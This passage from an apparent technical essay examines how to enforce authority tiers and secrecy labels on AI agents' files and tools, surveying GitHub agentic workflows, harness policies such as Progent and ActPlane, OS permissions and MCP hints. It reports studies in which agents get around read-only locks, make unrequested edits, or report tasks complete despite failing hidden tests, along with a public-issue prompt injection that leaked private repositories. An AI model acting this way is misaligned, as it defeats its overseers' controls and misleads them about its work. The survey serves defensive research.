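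Secrecy is a larger gap. In its 2026 post, GitHub Next wrote that the system tracks secrecy labels but does not yet enforce them, so integrity filtering can't prevent leaks from one repository to another. Suppose the ticket desk has read the staff guide in the private repository and then tries to quote it in a public reply. The agent has the tag `repo:shop/staff`, a public issue has no secrecy tags, and the write rule would fail:

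`{} ⊉ {repo:shop/staff}`

An enforcing monitor would refuse the reply. The monitor that GitHub Next describes would only record the flow.

According to GitHub's FAQ, an agent can read a second private repository only if the workflow's author gives it a token that covers that repository. In July 2026, Levi reported in *GitLost*, for the security company Noma, that an outsider with no credentials could use a public issue to make an agent with such access publish the contents of private repositories. GitHub's response is known only from second-hand accounts, which differ. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that month that GitHub had not documented the flaw. *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word*, in the newsletter of the security vendor Kiteworks, said that GitHub updated its documentation after the disclosure. Both relay Noma's view that the underlying weakness remains.

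To address this gap, the general release added enclaves, which Rojas, citing other coverage, describes as designed to prevent leaks in workflows that span several repositories. An enclave isolates the place where an agent runs, so this doesn't show that GitHub now enforces its secrecy labels. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) adds that the read-only default and the separate write jobs don't protect a workflow whose author grants write permission directly or adds custom jobs. For the shop, the simplest way to protect the staff guide is to give the ticket desk no token for the private repository.

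## Do agents obey a tier they can only read?

GitHub's gateway works whether or not the model behaves well. No program yet enforces Livepeer's `authority` field or the Accountable Surface levels, so a tier in those schemes is text in the model's context and protects a file only if the model acts on it.

People disagree about how much protection a tier gives if the agent can only read it. Some expect a capable model that reads "locked" to leave the file alone, because developers already train models to prioritize some instructions over others. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe et al., 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes this training as a powerful way to improve several aspects of safety and security at once. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026), which tested four coding agents, takes the opposite view and argues that a rules file is advice, while a gate determines what the agent can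 do.

A direct test would give agents the same files with and without a tier in the frontmatter, leave every file editable, and count the edits that the tier forbids. The closest experiments instead test a page of rules, files that the operating system protects from changes, and numbered instructions, so their results apply to tiers only by analogy.

### A page of rules at four boundaries

Dhuri, an independent researcher, published the hypotheses and analysis code before running the study on 24 and 25 October 2026. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, Codex CLI with GPT-6.1 Sol, Google's Gemini CLI, and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. They worked on small software projects with no rules file, a 278-word rules file, or a neutral file of about the same length that contained no checkable rule. The neutral file helps to separate the effect of the rules from the effect of having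 more text to read. Dhuri turned off the prompts that ask a person for permission, to measure the effect of the file on its own.

Four sets of projects tempted the agent to cross a boundary. Three of them, with five projects each, used a mock web service. In the fourth, a project file recommended an invented software package that the task did not need. Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode ran these sets, but Gemini CLI did not because its prepaid credit ran out. In each set, the rules file had one extra rule about that boundary, such as never using a credential that the agent was not given for the task. This part of the study comes closest to a tier, because a short written rule covers one definite action.

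The gate was a filter between the agent and the mock service, with no model in it. It compared each request with a fixed list of forbidden ones, refused any match and logged the attempt. The table shows how many runs out of 15 included the forbidden act.

| Forbidden act | No file, behind the gate | Rules file, behind the gate | Neutral file, no gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using an old route marked "do not use" after the approved one refuses | 1 | 0 | 1 |
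| Calling a destructive administrator's route | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Sending data to an address named in a planted instruction | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Adding the invented package (no gate in any condition) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With the gate in place, agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 steps, 3 without the rules file and 2 with it. All five were OpenCode steps, in which it made 11 such requests, and the gate blocked every one. Claude Code and Codex CLI made no attempts in 60 steps. Dhuri points out that the gate could block the requests only because each boundary could be listed in advance.

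The study provides much less evidence about the rules file because of a scripting error. Dhuri had planned to run the no-file and rules-file conditions both with and without the gate at the three web-service boundaries, but the script ran them only with the gate, an error Dhuri discovered on 12 November. The study therefore doesn't show how often the agents would have crossed these boundaries with only the rules file to restrain them. The neutral-file runs had no gate, but they don't show this either because the neutral file contained no rule to obey.

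The attempts are too rare to compare. If the true rates were 3 in 45 and 2 in 45, a study would need roughly 1,700 runs in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. In six of the 90 steps, the gate had also removed the planted instruction from the service's reply, so the agent had nothing to resist. The package boundary had no gate, so it did test the file's effect. But no agent added the package in the runs with no file or with the rules file, and only Codex CLI added it with the neutral file, once.

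One result suggests that a written rule changed an agent's behavior. In the destructive-route projects, OpenCode could find a powerful access token that the task did not need. It used the token in all five runs without a file and in four of five with the neutral file. With the rules file, it tried to use the token in one run, and the gate blocked it. Dhuri considers five runs too few to prove an effect. Still, OpenCode was the agent most inclined to cross the boundaries, and the rule named this exact act.

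### A rule that one agent took too far

The rules file had a larger effect on ordinary programming tasks, mainly for Codex CLI. Dhuri scored these tasks with tests written from the task descriptions and stored where the agents couldn't read them. Codex CLI passed 99.0% of the tests without a file, 100% with the neutral file, and 67.7% with the rules file. The other three agents' scores differed by less than 2.5 points between no file and the rules file.

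Two of the rules conflicted. One required an idempotency key for any operation a caller might retry, such as a payment. This key is a code that lets a system recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. The other rule was to implement exactly what the task asked for. Codex CLI added the key requirement to operations where the task had not mentioned it. The hidden tests never sent a key, so they failed. In 11 of 36 steps, Codex CLI's own tests passed and it reported the task complete, but fewer than half of the hidden tests passed.

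Dhuri had not planned this clash and accepts that Codex CLI's interpretation was defensible, since the file also called for the strictest reading of anything ambiguous. The file had no benefit to offset the loss, because the agents wrote none of the kinds of bugs Dhuri checked for, with or without it.

Codex CLI failed to obey only in a narrow sense, because it followed the file closely but gave one line more weight than the other three agents did. A precedence tier on each line could have made clear which line to follow. A single word such as `locked` leaves less to interpret than a paragraph about payments, but experiments with locked files show that even a short ban can be read in more than one way.

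### Files that refuse to change

Agrawal, Gil and Scheurer (2026), in *Door's Locked, Try the Window*, gave agents routine repairs to make in FastAPI, a widely used Python framework for web services. In five tasks, the bug was in a source file the agent could not change. In the other three, the agent could repair the source, but a locked test file expected the wrong behaviour. In all eight, no proper repair could make the tests pass, so the right response was for the agent to stop, or fix what it could, and tell the user about the lock.

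The request did not mention the lock, and the agent discovered it when a write failed. The operating system also blocked the usual ways of removing it. Agrawal and colleagues counted a run as circumvention if the agent still made the tests pass by a route the lock did not cover. When the source was locked, this happened in 100% of runs with Claude Opus 4.6, 89% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 99% with GPT-5.4. When the tests were locked, the rates were 40%, 66% and 94%. The researchers suggest that agents respected the lock on the tests more often because repairing the source had already completed part of the job.

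They then added a sentence or two to the request. The table gives the results for locked source files. The figures in its third row are calculated from the published counts.

| Added to the request | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 89% | 99% |
| "Don't edit read only files." | 100% | 100% | 46% |
| A ban on gaining access and creating workarounds | 24% | 22% | 94% |
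| The same ban, plus an instruction to report the issue and stop | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only an instruction to stop and report if the bug is in a read-only file | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A plain ban on editing did not restrain the two Claude models. In the transcripts, agents often took it to forbid changing the locked file but allow achieving the same result elsewhere. The longer ban worked better on the Claude models and worse on GPT-5.4. The researchers acknowledge that its wording was ambiguous and could be read as forbidding the two actions only in combination. Only an instruction to stop and report brought the rate to zero for every model.

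Wording unrelated to permissions also mattered. When the user pasted in a raw error log and asked for a fix, GPT-5.4's rate on locked source files fell from 99% to 10%, while the Claude models' rates hardly changed. Each rate for an altered request comes from 50 runs, ten for each of five tasks, so small differences mean little. But an 89-point drop is large enough to make a rate measured under one request a poor guide to what the same agent will do under another.

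The value `locked` resembles the plain ban, since it rules out an action and offers no alternative. The Accountable Surface level `advisory` is closer to "stop and report" because it lets an agent observe and propose when it can't edit, and it might work better for the same reason. However, the experiment varied sentences in a user's request, and a word in a file's frontmatter might influence an agent less.

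### The same lock with a written rule

Those models are now several releases old. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tested the newer GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K3. They also addressed the risk, present in any test of obedience, that a model may behave better when it recognises the test.

They drew 100 real sessions from SWE-Chat, a public collection of recorded work with coding agents, and cut each one off partway through. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, then played the user and supplied the results of the agent's tool calls. When a judge model compared the continued sessions with other real ones, it judged the continuations more realistic 42% of the time. The rate was 43% for the original sessions and 29% for scenarios written from scratch.

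In the locked-file scenario, the simulated user discusses a new feature with the agent and then asks for it. The feature requires changing one file, but trying to write to it returns a read-only error. GPT-5.6 Terra tried to get around the protection in 94 of the 100 sessions, and the lowest rate among the three models was 87%. The judge counted failed attempts too, whereas the FastAPI study counted only runs that ended with passing tests.

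An agent can't tell from a bare error whether somebody protected the file on purpose or set its permissions wrongly, and the agents tended to treat the error as a fault to repair. Lim and Neo therefore reran the same 100 sessions with a written policy, delivered as a CLAUDE.md file would be, that banned both editing read-only files and changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro no longer made any attempts in the 100 sessions, but Kimi K3 still tried in 13.

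In the sessions that Lim and Neo describe, Kimi K3 had read the rule. In one, it acknowledged that the restriction was firm and then looked for ways around it. In another, it tried to unlock the file, reread the rule, and put the change in a file it was allowed to edit instead. Its developer, Moonshot, had reported that the model could be excessively proactive.

This is the best evidence so far that agents might obey a tier they can only read. The permission setting marks a particular file, the policy explains what the mark means, and together they reduced attempts from about nine in ten to none for two of the three models. The result depends on the model, so a company that tested its labels with GPT-5.6 Terra and later switched to Kimi K3 would lose protection without changing any files.

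Zero violations in 100 sessions does not prove perfect obedience either, since an agent that broke the rule 3% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of committing none. The agents in this study also received two warnings, the policy and the failed write. A `locked` value in the frontmatter produces no error when the agent saves the file, so the agent would have to remember the label before saving.

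The method has other weaknesses. The tool results were simulated, one DeepSeek model judged another, and every session had begun with Claude Code although none of the tested models was Claude. The judge's verdicts have some support from a human annotator, who reviewed ten of the locked-file sessions without seeing the verdicts and agreed with the judge on all eight that the annotator could decide.

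The results of the two locked-file studies seem to conflict on written bans, since "Don't edit read only files" left the Claude 4.6 models at 100%. But the studies used different models and wording, and the ban was in the user's request in one and in a rules file in the other. The pressure on the agents also differed, because those in the FastAPI study had a clear target, a failing test that they could fix only with a workaround. Any of these differences could explain the gap, and neither study varied them one at a time.

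### Numbers that say which instruction wins

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test of precedence tiers in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*. They attached a numbered privilege tag to each instruction in a prompt. A short preface told the model to follow as many instructions as possible and, where two conflicted, to obey the one with the lower number. For example, if an instruction tagged 3 called for indenting code with tabs and one tagged 7 called for spaces, the model was supposed to use tabs.

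The benchmark has 853 tasks, 427 in programming and 426 based on the instructions of 46 real agents. Each task has up to 12 authority levels. The team assigned the levels at random, so a model could not succeed by following the instruction that sounded more important or the one that came last. None of the conflicts was disguised as an attack.

Even so, leading models passed only about 40% of the tasks, and the best stayed below 50%. One missed instruction failed the whole task, and the tasks based on real agents had about 13 instructions on average. A model that got each of 13 right 93% of the time, independently, would pass only 39% of such tasks. The low pass rate therefore doesn't mean that models choose the wrong side in most conflicts. Some of the misses may be ordinary lapses in following instructions. But accuracy fell as the number of levels grew while the rest of the task stayed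 equally hard, so the ranking itself caused part of the difficulty.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 also lost over 8% when only the format of the tags changed, for example to a scale on which the higher number wins. The choice of numbers affected the models too, even when the order stayed the same. Agents might therefore obey a scheme that calls its top level T0 more or less reliably than one that calls it 100, although a program would treat the two identically.

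Zhang and colleagues' work is a reason to be cautious about relying on a model to apply six ranks consistently in a scheme like Livepeer's. But they don't test whether an agent refrains from editing a document, and they assume that the harness supplies the numbers, whereas an agent that may edit a document can usually change the tier in its frontmatter too.

### Training models to rank instructions by source

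The numbered tags extend the instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024. It ranks instructions by the channel through which they reach the model, and they trained models to follow it. According to Guo and colleagues, the original order put the system message first, then the user, then the results of tools, and OpenAI later added a developer level below the system message. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if doing so doesn't break a higher one. If the system message allows answers in English or French and the user asks for French, the model should answer in French. If a web page that the agent opens then contains an instruction to answer in German, the model should ignore that instruction. Early work concentrated on two levels. In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025), a second model rewrote half of the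 users' requests to contradict the system prompt, and training rewarded the model being trained for working out which to follow.

Results have improved since, but models are still not fully reliable. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini against an attacker model that revised its conflicting messages based on the answers it got. Across 16 tests, the average share of answers that followed the higher-ranked instruction rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against human attackers who adapted their approach, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so about one attempt in eight still succeeded. For conflicts between the system and developer levels, it stayed at 86%. The quality of ordinary conversation dropped slightly. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the hierarchy to five levels, from the platform's own rules down to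 data and tool results. A model must then rank ten pairs of levels correctly, and twelve levels would give 66 pairs. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that, despite such training, a model can still give a user's request too much weight against the system's instructions.

Better training of this kind would not, by itself, make agents respect tiers on documents. The shop's locked refund policy, its editable support guide and the customer's ticket all reach the model as tool results, so a hierarchy based on channels ranks them equally. Suppose the policy's frontmatter reads `status: locked` and an employee asks the agent to change the refund period to 45 days. The request is a user message and the label is part of a tool result, so a model that followed the hierarchy perfectly could even conclude that the request outranks the lock.

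The shop can avoid this by putting the rule in the system message, for example "never edit a file whose status is locked". The label then states a fact about the file, and the instruction to act on it comes from the top level. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) illustrates this distinction between data and instructions with an email that is plain data in one context and carries an instruction in another. With the rule in the system message, the employee's request conflicts with a system instruction, and developers train models to resolve that kind of conflict. The same reasoning favours a short general rule in the standing instructions over explanations repeated in each file.

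### An experiment that could settle it

A direct test could use the shop's own files and vary only what the agent reads about them. It would need at least four conditions:

| Condition | What the agent reads | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| No label | The files alone | Shows how often the agent edits the file anyway |
| Neutral label | A field of the same length, such as `status: indexed` | Separates the meaning of the label from the effect of extra text |
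| Tier label | `status: locked` or `status: editable` | Tests the label on its own |
| Tier label and rule | The same label, with a rule in the system message that explains it | Tests whether the agent needs the rule to act on the label |

In every condition, a program should record the agent's writes without blocking them, and the files should be copies that nobody uses. This would show what agents do without a gate, which Dhuri's results could not. The labels should be assigned to files at random, as Zhang and colleagues did with privilege numbers. If the refund policy were always the locked file, an agent might leave it alone because of its title, and the experiment would wrongly attribute that to the label.

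Half of the tasks should require changes to editable files. Otherwise, an agent that refused every edit would get a perfect score, even though it could not correct the shop's support guide. The researchers should also vary the request, since pasting in an error log was enough to change GPT-5.4's behavior. They should also vary the time between reading the label and writing to the file. Dhuri tested whether agents follow rules less closely as a three-step task goes on and found a small change that could have been chance, but real sessions may run much longer.

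The number of runs needed depends on how often agents edit the protected file when it has no label. If they did so 90% of the time and a label halved that rate, about 16 runs in each condition would usually reveal the effect. If the label reduced the rate from 15% to 5%, the study would need about 140 in each condition. Tasks like the locked-file ones, in which the obvious way to succeed is to edit the protected file, would therefore need far fewer runs than tasks in which agents rarely cross the boundary, as in Dhuri's study.

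The test should cover several models, including one, such as Kimi K3, that has ignored a written rule before. It should also include tickets in which the customer claims that finance has lifted the lock, because an agent might obey the label every time no one disputes it and still accept a false claim of approval.

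## Where must the check stand?

A company that can't rely on the model to obey a tier needs a program to enforce the tier. Operating systems have had such programs for decades, so it is fair to ask why anyone should build another.

### The case for ordinary permissions

On Linux, every file has an owner and a group, with separate read (`r`) and write (`w`) permissions for the owner, the group and everyone else. The online shop could store two of its files like this:

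```
rw-r-----   finance   support   refund-policy.md
rw-rw----   finance   support   support-guide.md
```

Finance may change both files. Support staff, and an agent with its own account in the support group, may read both but change only the guide. The kernel, the core of the operating system, applies these settings regardless of the text in the agent's context. The shop would also have to protect the folder, because anyone who can write to a folder can usually delete a file in it and create a new one with the same name.

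Commercial platforms use the same kind of control. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), AWS Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, leaves tool permissions to IAM, the system that already manages access to the rest of Amazon's cloud.

A separate list of protected files also takes work to maintain. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) describes a deny list, a set of command patterns that the harness refuses, which protected two paths in a research project. The list grew from 14 rules to 586 in five weeks. The last revision fixed an oversight by blocking 15 commands for the protected file that had been blocked only for the protected folder. Roy now generates the rules from a single inventory. The shop could similarly have a script set the file permissions from the tiers, so people would maintain only one record.

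### The borrowed account

File permissions protect the refund policy only if the agent has its own account. Many agents run under the account of the person who started them, so they have that person's permissions. If the finance manager asks an agent to sort support tickets, the kernel treats the agent's edits to the refund policy as hers. A ticket asking for 45 days could then lead the agent to change the policy, even though every permission was set correctly.

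*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployed system in which scientists use coding agents to build and run large computations on shared computers. By design, each agent runs under the scientist's account and submits jobs with the scientist's credentials. The operators can therefore trace every job to a person, and the agent never has a privilege that the person lacks. The team did this without changing the underlying scheduler, which supports the sceptic's case.

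However, the scientist's permissions alone would let the agent do too much, so the team also set approval rules in the agents' harnesses:

| Action | Default rule |
|---|---|
| Reading logs, run records and documentation | No approval |
| Editing the user's workflow and data folders | No approval |
| Writing elsewhere in the user's home folder | Always ask |
| Submitting a workflow to the shared computers | Always ask, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands |

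The rest of the home folder has a rule because the agent's own settings are there, and an agent that changed them could remove the other rules. These defaults in effect give each folder a tier. Ordinary permissions could not do this, since the scientist may write to all of them.

In one case, the agent repaired a computation that reconstructs images of a black hole. After two failed runs, it found that several software images were missing, rebuilt them with the user's approval, and resubmitted the job, which finished without errors. The approvals did not prevent the repair. But Thareja and colleagues chose the cases themselves and have not measured how often an approval stops a harmful action, and most users so far are developers or close collaborators.

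Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposed systems for setting an agent's permissions user by user and compared them with five commercial agents. They found sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control, particularly between the academic proposals and commercial products. A person may therefore have no easy way to give an agent access to only part of an account.

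A separate account for the agent would answer much of this objection but would not cover every tier. Linux has no permission for "may propose a change", and it can't distinguish an edit that finance requested from one that a ticket prompted. Git also doesn't record a file's owner or write permissions, so an agent that downloads the shop's repository owns every file in its copy, including the refund policy.

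### Five places to check

A check can act only on the information that reaches it, and it can prevent only what has not yet happened.

| Place | Information it can use | What it misses | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The user's request, the label and everything else in the context | Rules it overlooks or misreads, and false claims it believes | After reading, and before writing if it obeys |
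| Harness | The tool, its arguments and the item's label | What a script or program does after it starts | Before reading and before writing |
| Operating system or sandbox | The account, program, path or network address | What a change means, and usually why a program opens a file | Before reading and before writing |
| Service that holds the data | The account or token, and the exact record requested | Why the agent wants the record, and copies stored elsewhere | Before reading and before writing |
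| Review before merging | The full text of the proposed change | What the agent read or sent, and changes outside the repository | After the agent writes to its own copy, before the shared version changes |

Only a check that runs before the agent reads the content, such as GitHub's gateway, can enforce secrecy labels and minimum integrity. The model itself and the reviewer act too late. A ban on changing the shared refund policy can also be enforced later, because a reviewer can still reject the edit after the agent has drafted it.

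### Checking each tool call

A new check usually goes in the harness, because the harness already handles every tool call. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists permission checks, policy rules, argument validation and human approval among the controls a harness can apply before a tool runs. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these in one system.

A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under certain conditions on its arguments, and it can specify what happens to a refused call. In simplified form, the shop's policy might be:

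```
forbid edit_file  when path matches "policies/.*"
       otherwise return "Finance must approve this change."
allow  edit_file  when path == "guides/support.md"
allow  read_file  when path matches ".*"
```

When the agent calls `edit_file` on the refund policy, Progent collects the rules for that tool and tests the `forbid` rules first. The path matches one, so the agent receives the message and the file stays unchanged. Progent also blocks any call that matches no rule, such as an edit to AGENTS.md or a call to `delete_file`.

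Writing such a policy for every task would take too long, so Progent has an LLM write the first version from the user's request and propose updates as the agent learns more. The updates are risky because the LLM may have read an attacker's text. Progent therefore compares the old policy *P* with the proposed policy *P′*. If *A(P)* is the set of tool calls that *P* allows, the update takes effect automatically only when

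`A(P′) ⊆ A(P)`

An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true, checks whether the new policy allows anything that the old one refused. If a ticket says "update it everywhere" and the LLM proposes allowing edits to AGENTS.md, the solver finds a newly permitted call, and the update waits for approval. A company can also write fixed policies that take priority over the LLM's, which would be the natural place for a locked tier.

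Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o. On AgentDojo, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on another benchmark, ASB, from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these runs, they approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. On AgentDojo, the first policy alone reduced the rate to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from limiting the agent before it read anything. Progent does not check the agent's text output, so a reply promising a customer 45 days would pass.

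### What changed when the files were limited

The attacks in those tests came from outsiders. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measures how often coding agents go beyond an ordinary request that nobody has tampered with. Its tasks come from 115 real software projects and fall into three groups: writing a missing function, deleting or moving code and files, and running or testing a function. The benchmark records unrequested actions, such as changing an unrelated file, as well as failures to do the job.

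Agents often changed more than they were asked to. When asked to write a function, agents using GPT-5 in the OpenHands harness also altered its supplied description in 59% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash, in the same harness, changed unrelated files in 30% of the tasks that only required running or testing code. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 8.5%. All these models are now several releases old. Do and colleagues trace many of the unrequested changes in OpenHands to a file tool that combines reading and writing, so an agent with a read-only task can still write.

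They then compared written rules in the prompt with Progent policies that limited which files an agent could create, change or delete. Both harnesses ran Gemini 2.5 Flash, and lower figures are better:

| Share of cases, averaged over the three groups | smolagents: no limits / written rules / Progent | OpenHands: no limits / written rules / Progent |
|---|---|---|
| Changed an unrelated file | 5.3% / 4.8% / not reported | 15.2% / 10.7% / not reported |
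| Altered supplied code or its description | 11.9% / 11.7% / 8.7% | 16.9% / 18.6% / 13.4% |
| Changed the software environment unnecessarily | 6.5% / 8.3% / 2.5% | 26.2% / 17.6% / 12.2% |
| Did not complete the task | 32.1% / 44.0% / 29.0% | 40.1% / 46.9% / 30.1% |

Do and colleagues did not report how often agents created, changed or deleted files under Progent, because Progent's policies restricted those actions. Those rates would have been the closest measure of an authority tier. They also warn against comparing the environment figures directly, since Progent blocked some actions that the other conditions allowed.

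The task completion results are more useful. Limiting the files did not make agents complete fewer tasks, while the written rules increased failures in both harnesses. The LLM that judged completion agreed with human annotators in only 72% of the cases they checked, so the smaller differences may mean little. The team also wrote the policies by hand for tasks whose target files it knew, whereas a shop's agent often has to find out during a task which files need changing.

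Even with Progent, agents made unrequested changes inside files they were allowed to edit. A policy that lets an agent edit the support guide to correct spelling also lets it change the sentence about refunds. Unless that sentence is in its own file, a person has to review the change. A reviewer can compare every line with the request, whichever tool the agent used, but there is little evidence on how often reviewers catch such changes. Do and colleagues note that recent studies of rejected pull requests focus on failed automated tests and changes that break other software.

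### Routes that avoid the tool

A harness may block its editing tool and still let the agent edit files from the command line. For example, OpenCode's Plan setting restricts its main agent's file editing but leaves it the shell, a program that runs typed commands. Chen and colleagues compared Plan with the ordinary Build setting on 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project, and found that the agent could reach the same 537 under both. Gemini CLI's Plan setting removes the shell. This closed the route, but the agent could then reach only 76 outcomes, compared with 552 in the other Gemini settings.

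Approval is a compromise because the agent keeps its abilities but can't use all of them alone. Chen and colleagues found that in Codex's two approval settings, 279 of the 597 possible outcomes needed a second party, either the user or a reviewing model. With Full Access, the agent could reach all of them alone. They counted what each setting makes possible, not how often agents do it.

The operating system can catch a write made by a script. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) checks actions inside the Linux kernel, where it covers the agent and every program the agent starts. A harness that inspects tool calls can check only the command "run this script", but ActPlane can stop the script when it tries to commit changes to Git. An administrator loads rules before the agent starts, and the agent can add restrictions but can't remove the administrator's.

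Ordinary sandboxes also act at this level, but they usually return a bare error such as "operation not permitted". Agents in the locked-file experiments often treated such errors as faults to work around. ActPlane gives a reason with each refusal and can suggest a remedy, such as running the tests before committing. On the team's own benchmark, it resolved 2.0 to 3.2 times as many violations as the four alternatives, which included a prompt filter and FIDES, and it added 1.9% to the agents' running time.

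ActPlane doesn't inspect the contents of files, so it can't enforce many rules. Zheng and colleagues extracted 1,361 policies from the rules files of 64 popular projects. LLMs classified the policies, and people checked a sample. The kernel could enforce 45%, some of which depend on the order of several actions. Another 38% require a program to inspect a file's text. The remaining 17% concern matters such as reasoning or style, which only a model or a person can judge.

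Of the policies that software could in principle check, only 26% specified every command and path. Another 64% depended on knowledge of the project. For instance, the kernel can block writes, but it can't enforce "Never modify upstream source code" until someone identifies the upstream files. A tier on those files would supply that information, which answers part of the sceptic's objection.

### One file, two readers

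Even a check at the file can't always tell a permitted read from a forbidden one. Roy runs a coding agent on a program that simulates fluid flow. Some of the program's files contain unpublished or licensed models that must not leave the machine. The compiler needs to open those files, but the agent must not, because anything it reads goes to the model provider. The agent's job is to edit the code, build it and fix the errors, so it also has to start the compiler.

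Four mechanisms separate the agent from the files, and each lacks the fact on which the rule depends:

| Mechanism | What it can specify | Why it can't separate the two reads |
|---|---|---|
| Container | A user account and the folders available to it | The agent and the compiler share both |
| Harness's permission rules | The text of a command and a path | They don't identify the program that opens the file |
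| Harness's sandbox | A path | The compiler and the agent need different answers for the same path |
| Instruction file | The whole rule, in plain language | It relies on the agent to comply |

A check at the file itself can't distinguish a read by the agent from a read by the compiler, because the agent's shell starts the compiler, which then runs under the agent's account. The reads differ in their purpose and in where the contents go afterwards. Security researchers call rules that separate reads by purpose "purpose-based access control", but an operating system can observe only clues to a purpose, such as which program started which.

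Roy listed 15 ways a protected file could reach the agent. The permission rules and the sandbox together blocked ten. Each of the other five used a program, such as the compiler, that the agent may start for a legitimate reason. Roy tried only two routes, both of which the harness refused, and classified the rest from documentation and reasoning. No second person checked the classifications. The results apply to one product's settings and to a user who can't alter the kernel.

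ActPlane comes close to what Roy needs because it tracks which program started which. But a ban on the agent also applies to a compiler that the agent starts, so the build fails. If the administrator exempts the compiler, the agent can use it to print the file.

Roy's nearest workable solution moves the check to whoever holds the data. A second account owns the protected files and the build instructions. The agent submits its code, the second account builds it, and a filter returns only the information the agent needs. Protection then depends on the filter. Error messages often quote lines from a protected file, but if the agent receives only "pass" or "fail", it can't correct its own mistakes.

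This arrangement would suit the shop better than it suits Roy. Suppose the stock database includes confidential supplier prices, and the script that builds the product catalogue has to read them. The shop could run the script under a separate account and let the agent request a rebuild. The agent would receive the finished catalogue, which is public, so there would be little to filter.

### Tier, then content, then write

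Some harnesses refuse to edit a file that the agent hasn't read. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness, built for its experiments, in which every file action passes through three gates. The first rejects any path outside the project, including a path that leads there through a link. The second, a read-before-write gate, refuses to change an existing file unless the agent has read it in the current session, and compares hashes of the file's text to detect any changes since then. The third, a permission layer, allows the action, asks a person or denies it.

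The read-before-write rule prevents an agent from overwriting text it has never seen, but it also requires the agent to take in the body before any edit. The harness therefore has to check the tier before that read as well as before saving, in this order:

1. **Tier.** The agent asks to open the support guide. The harness reads the label alone and checks whether the agent may read the file. If not, the body never enters the context.
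2. **Content.** The harness loads the body and records its hash.
3. **Write.** The agent submits its edit. The harness recomputes the hash, and if it has changed, the agent must start again from the tier. Otherwise, the harness checks that the tier permits the edit and saves it.

Suppose finance locks the guide while the agent is working on it. If the label is in the frontmatter, locking the guide changes its hash, so the edit fails. If the label is in a separate register, the hash stays the same, so the harness must check the register again before saving.

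A read-before-write rule would block some legitimate actions. For example, the shop might want its agent to add entries to a complaints log without reading what other customers wrote. That would require a separate "append" tool whose permission doesn't depend on reading.

Fan and colleagues kept the three gates the same throughout their experiments, so they did not measure how many errors the gates prevent. They did compare the full set of tools with a version that had the shell but no file tools, and so lost the read-before-write rule that those tools enforce. Models that were good with the shell still worked effectively and cost substantially less to run. A company that drops the file tools to save money has to enforce its tiers in the operating system or sandbox. Neither interprets frontmatter, so a script would have to turn the labels into file permissions before the agent starts.

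## Who may set or raise a tier?

A gate enforces whatever label it reads, so anyone who can write the label can change what the gate allows. Suppose the online shop uses Livepeer's tiers, and its gate refuses every edit to the locked refund policy. A customer's ticket then misleads the agent into creating a new file in the decisions folder, marked `authority: T0`, that sets the refund period at 45 days. The new file outranks the refund policy, even though the agent never edited the policy.

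A tier label protects nothing if the agent or an attacker can write it. Some designers let an item carry its own tier label, or let the server that supplies the item assign one, and leave each reader to decide how far to trust it. Others accept a tier only if someone with authority has vouched for it. Self-declaration takes little work, because the author of a tool usually knows what it does. Vouching requires people to check the claims and a list of who may vouch.

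### MCP's hints

MCP lets servers describe themselves. A server sends each client (the part of an AI application that connects to it) a list of its tools, and since March 2025 it may attach annotations about how each tool behaves. A post on the Model Context Protocol blog describes four yes-or-no hints:

| Hint | Meaning of `true` | Default | What a client might do if it is `true` |
|---|---|---|---|
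| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | false | Skip the confirmation prompt |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite, not only add | true | Warn the user before the call |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | false | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties | true | Check the output for untrusted content |

By default, a client should treat a tool without annotations as one that may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat, and interacts with external entities.

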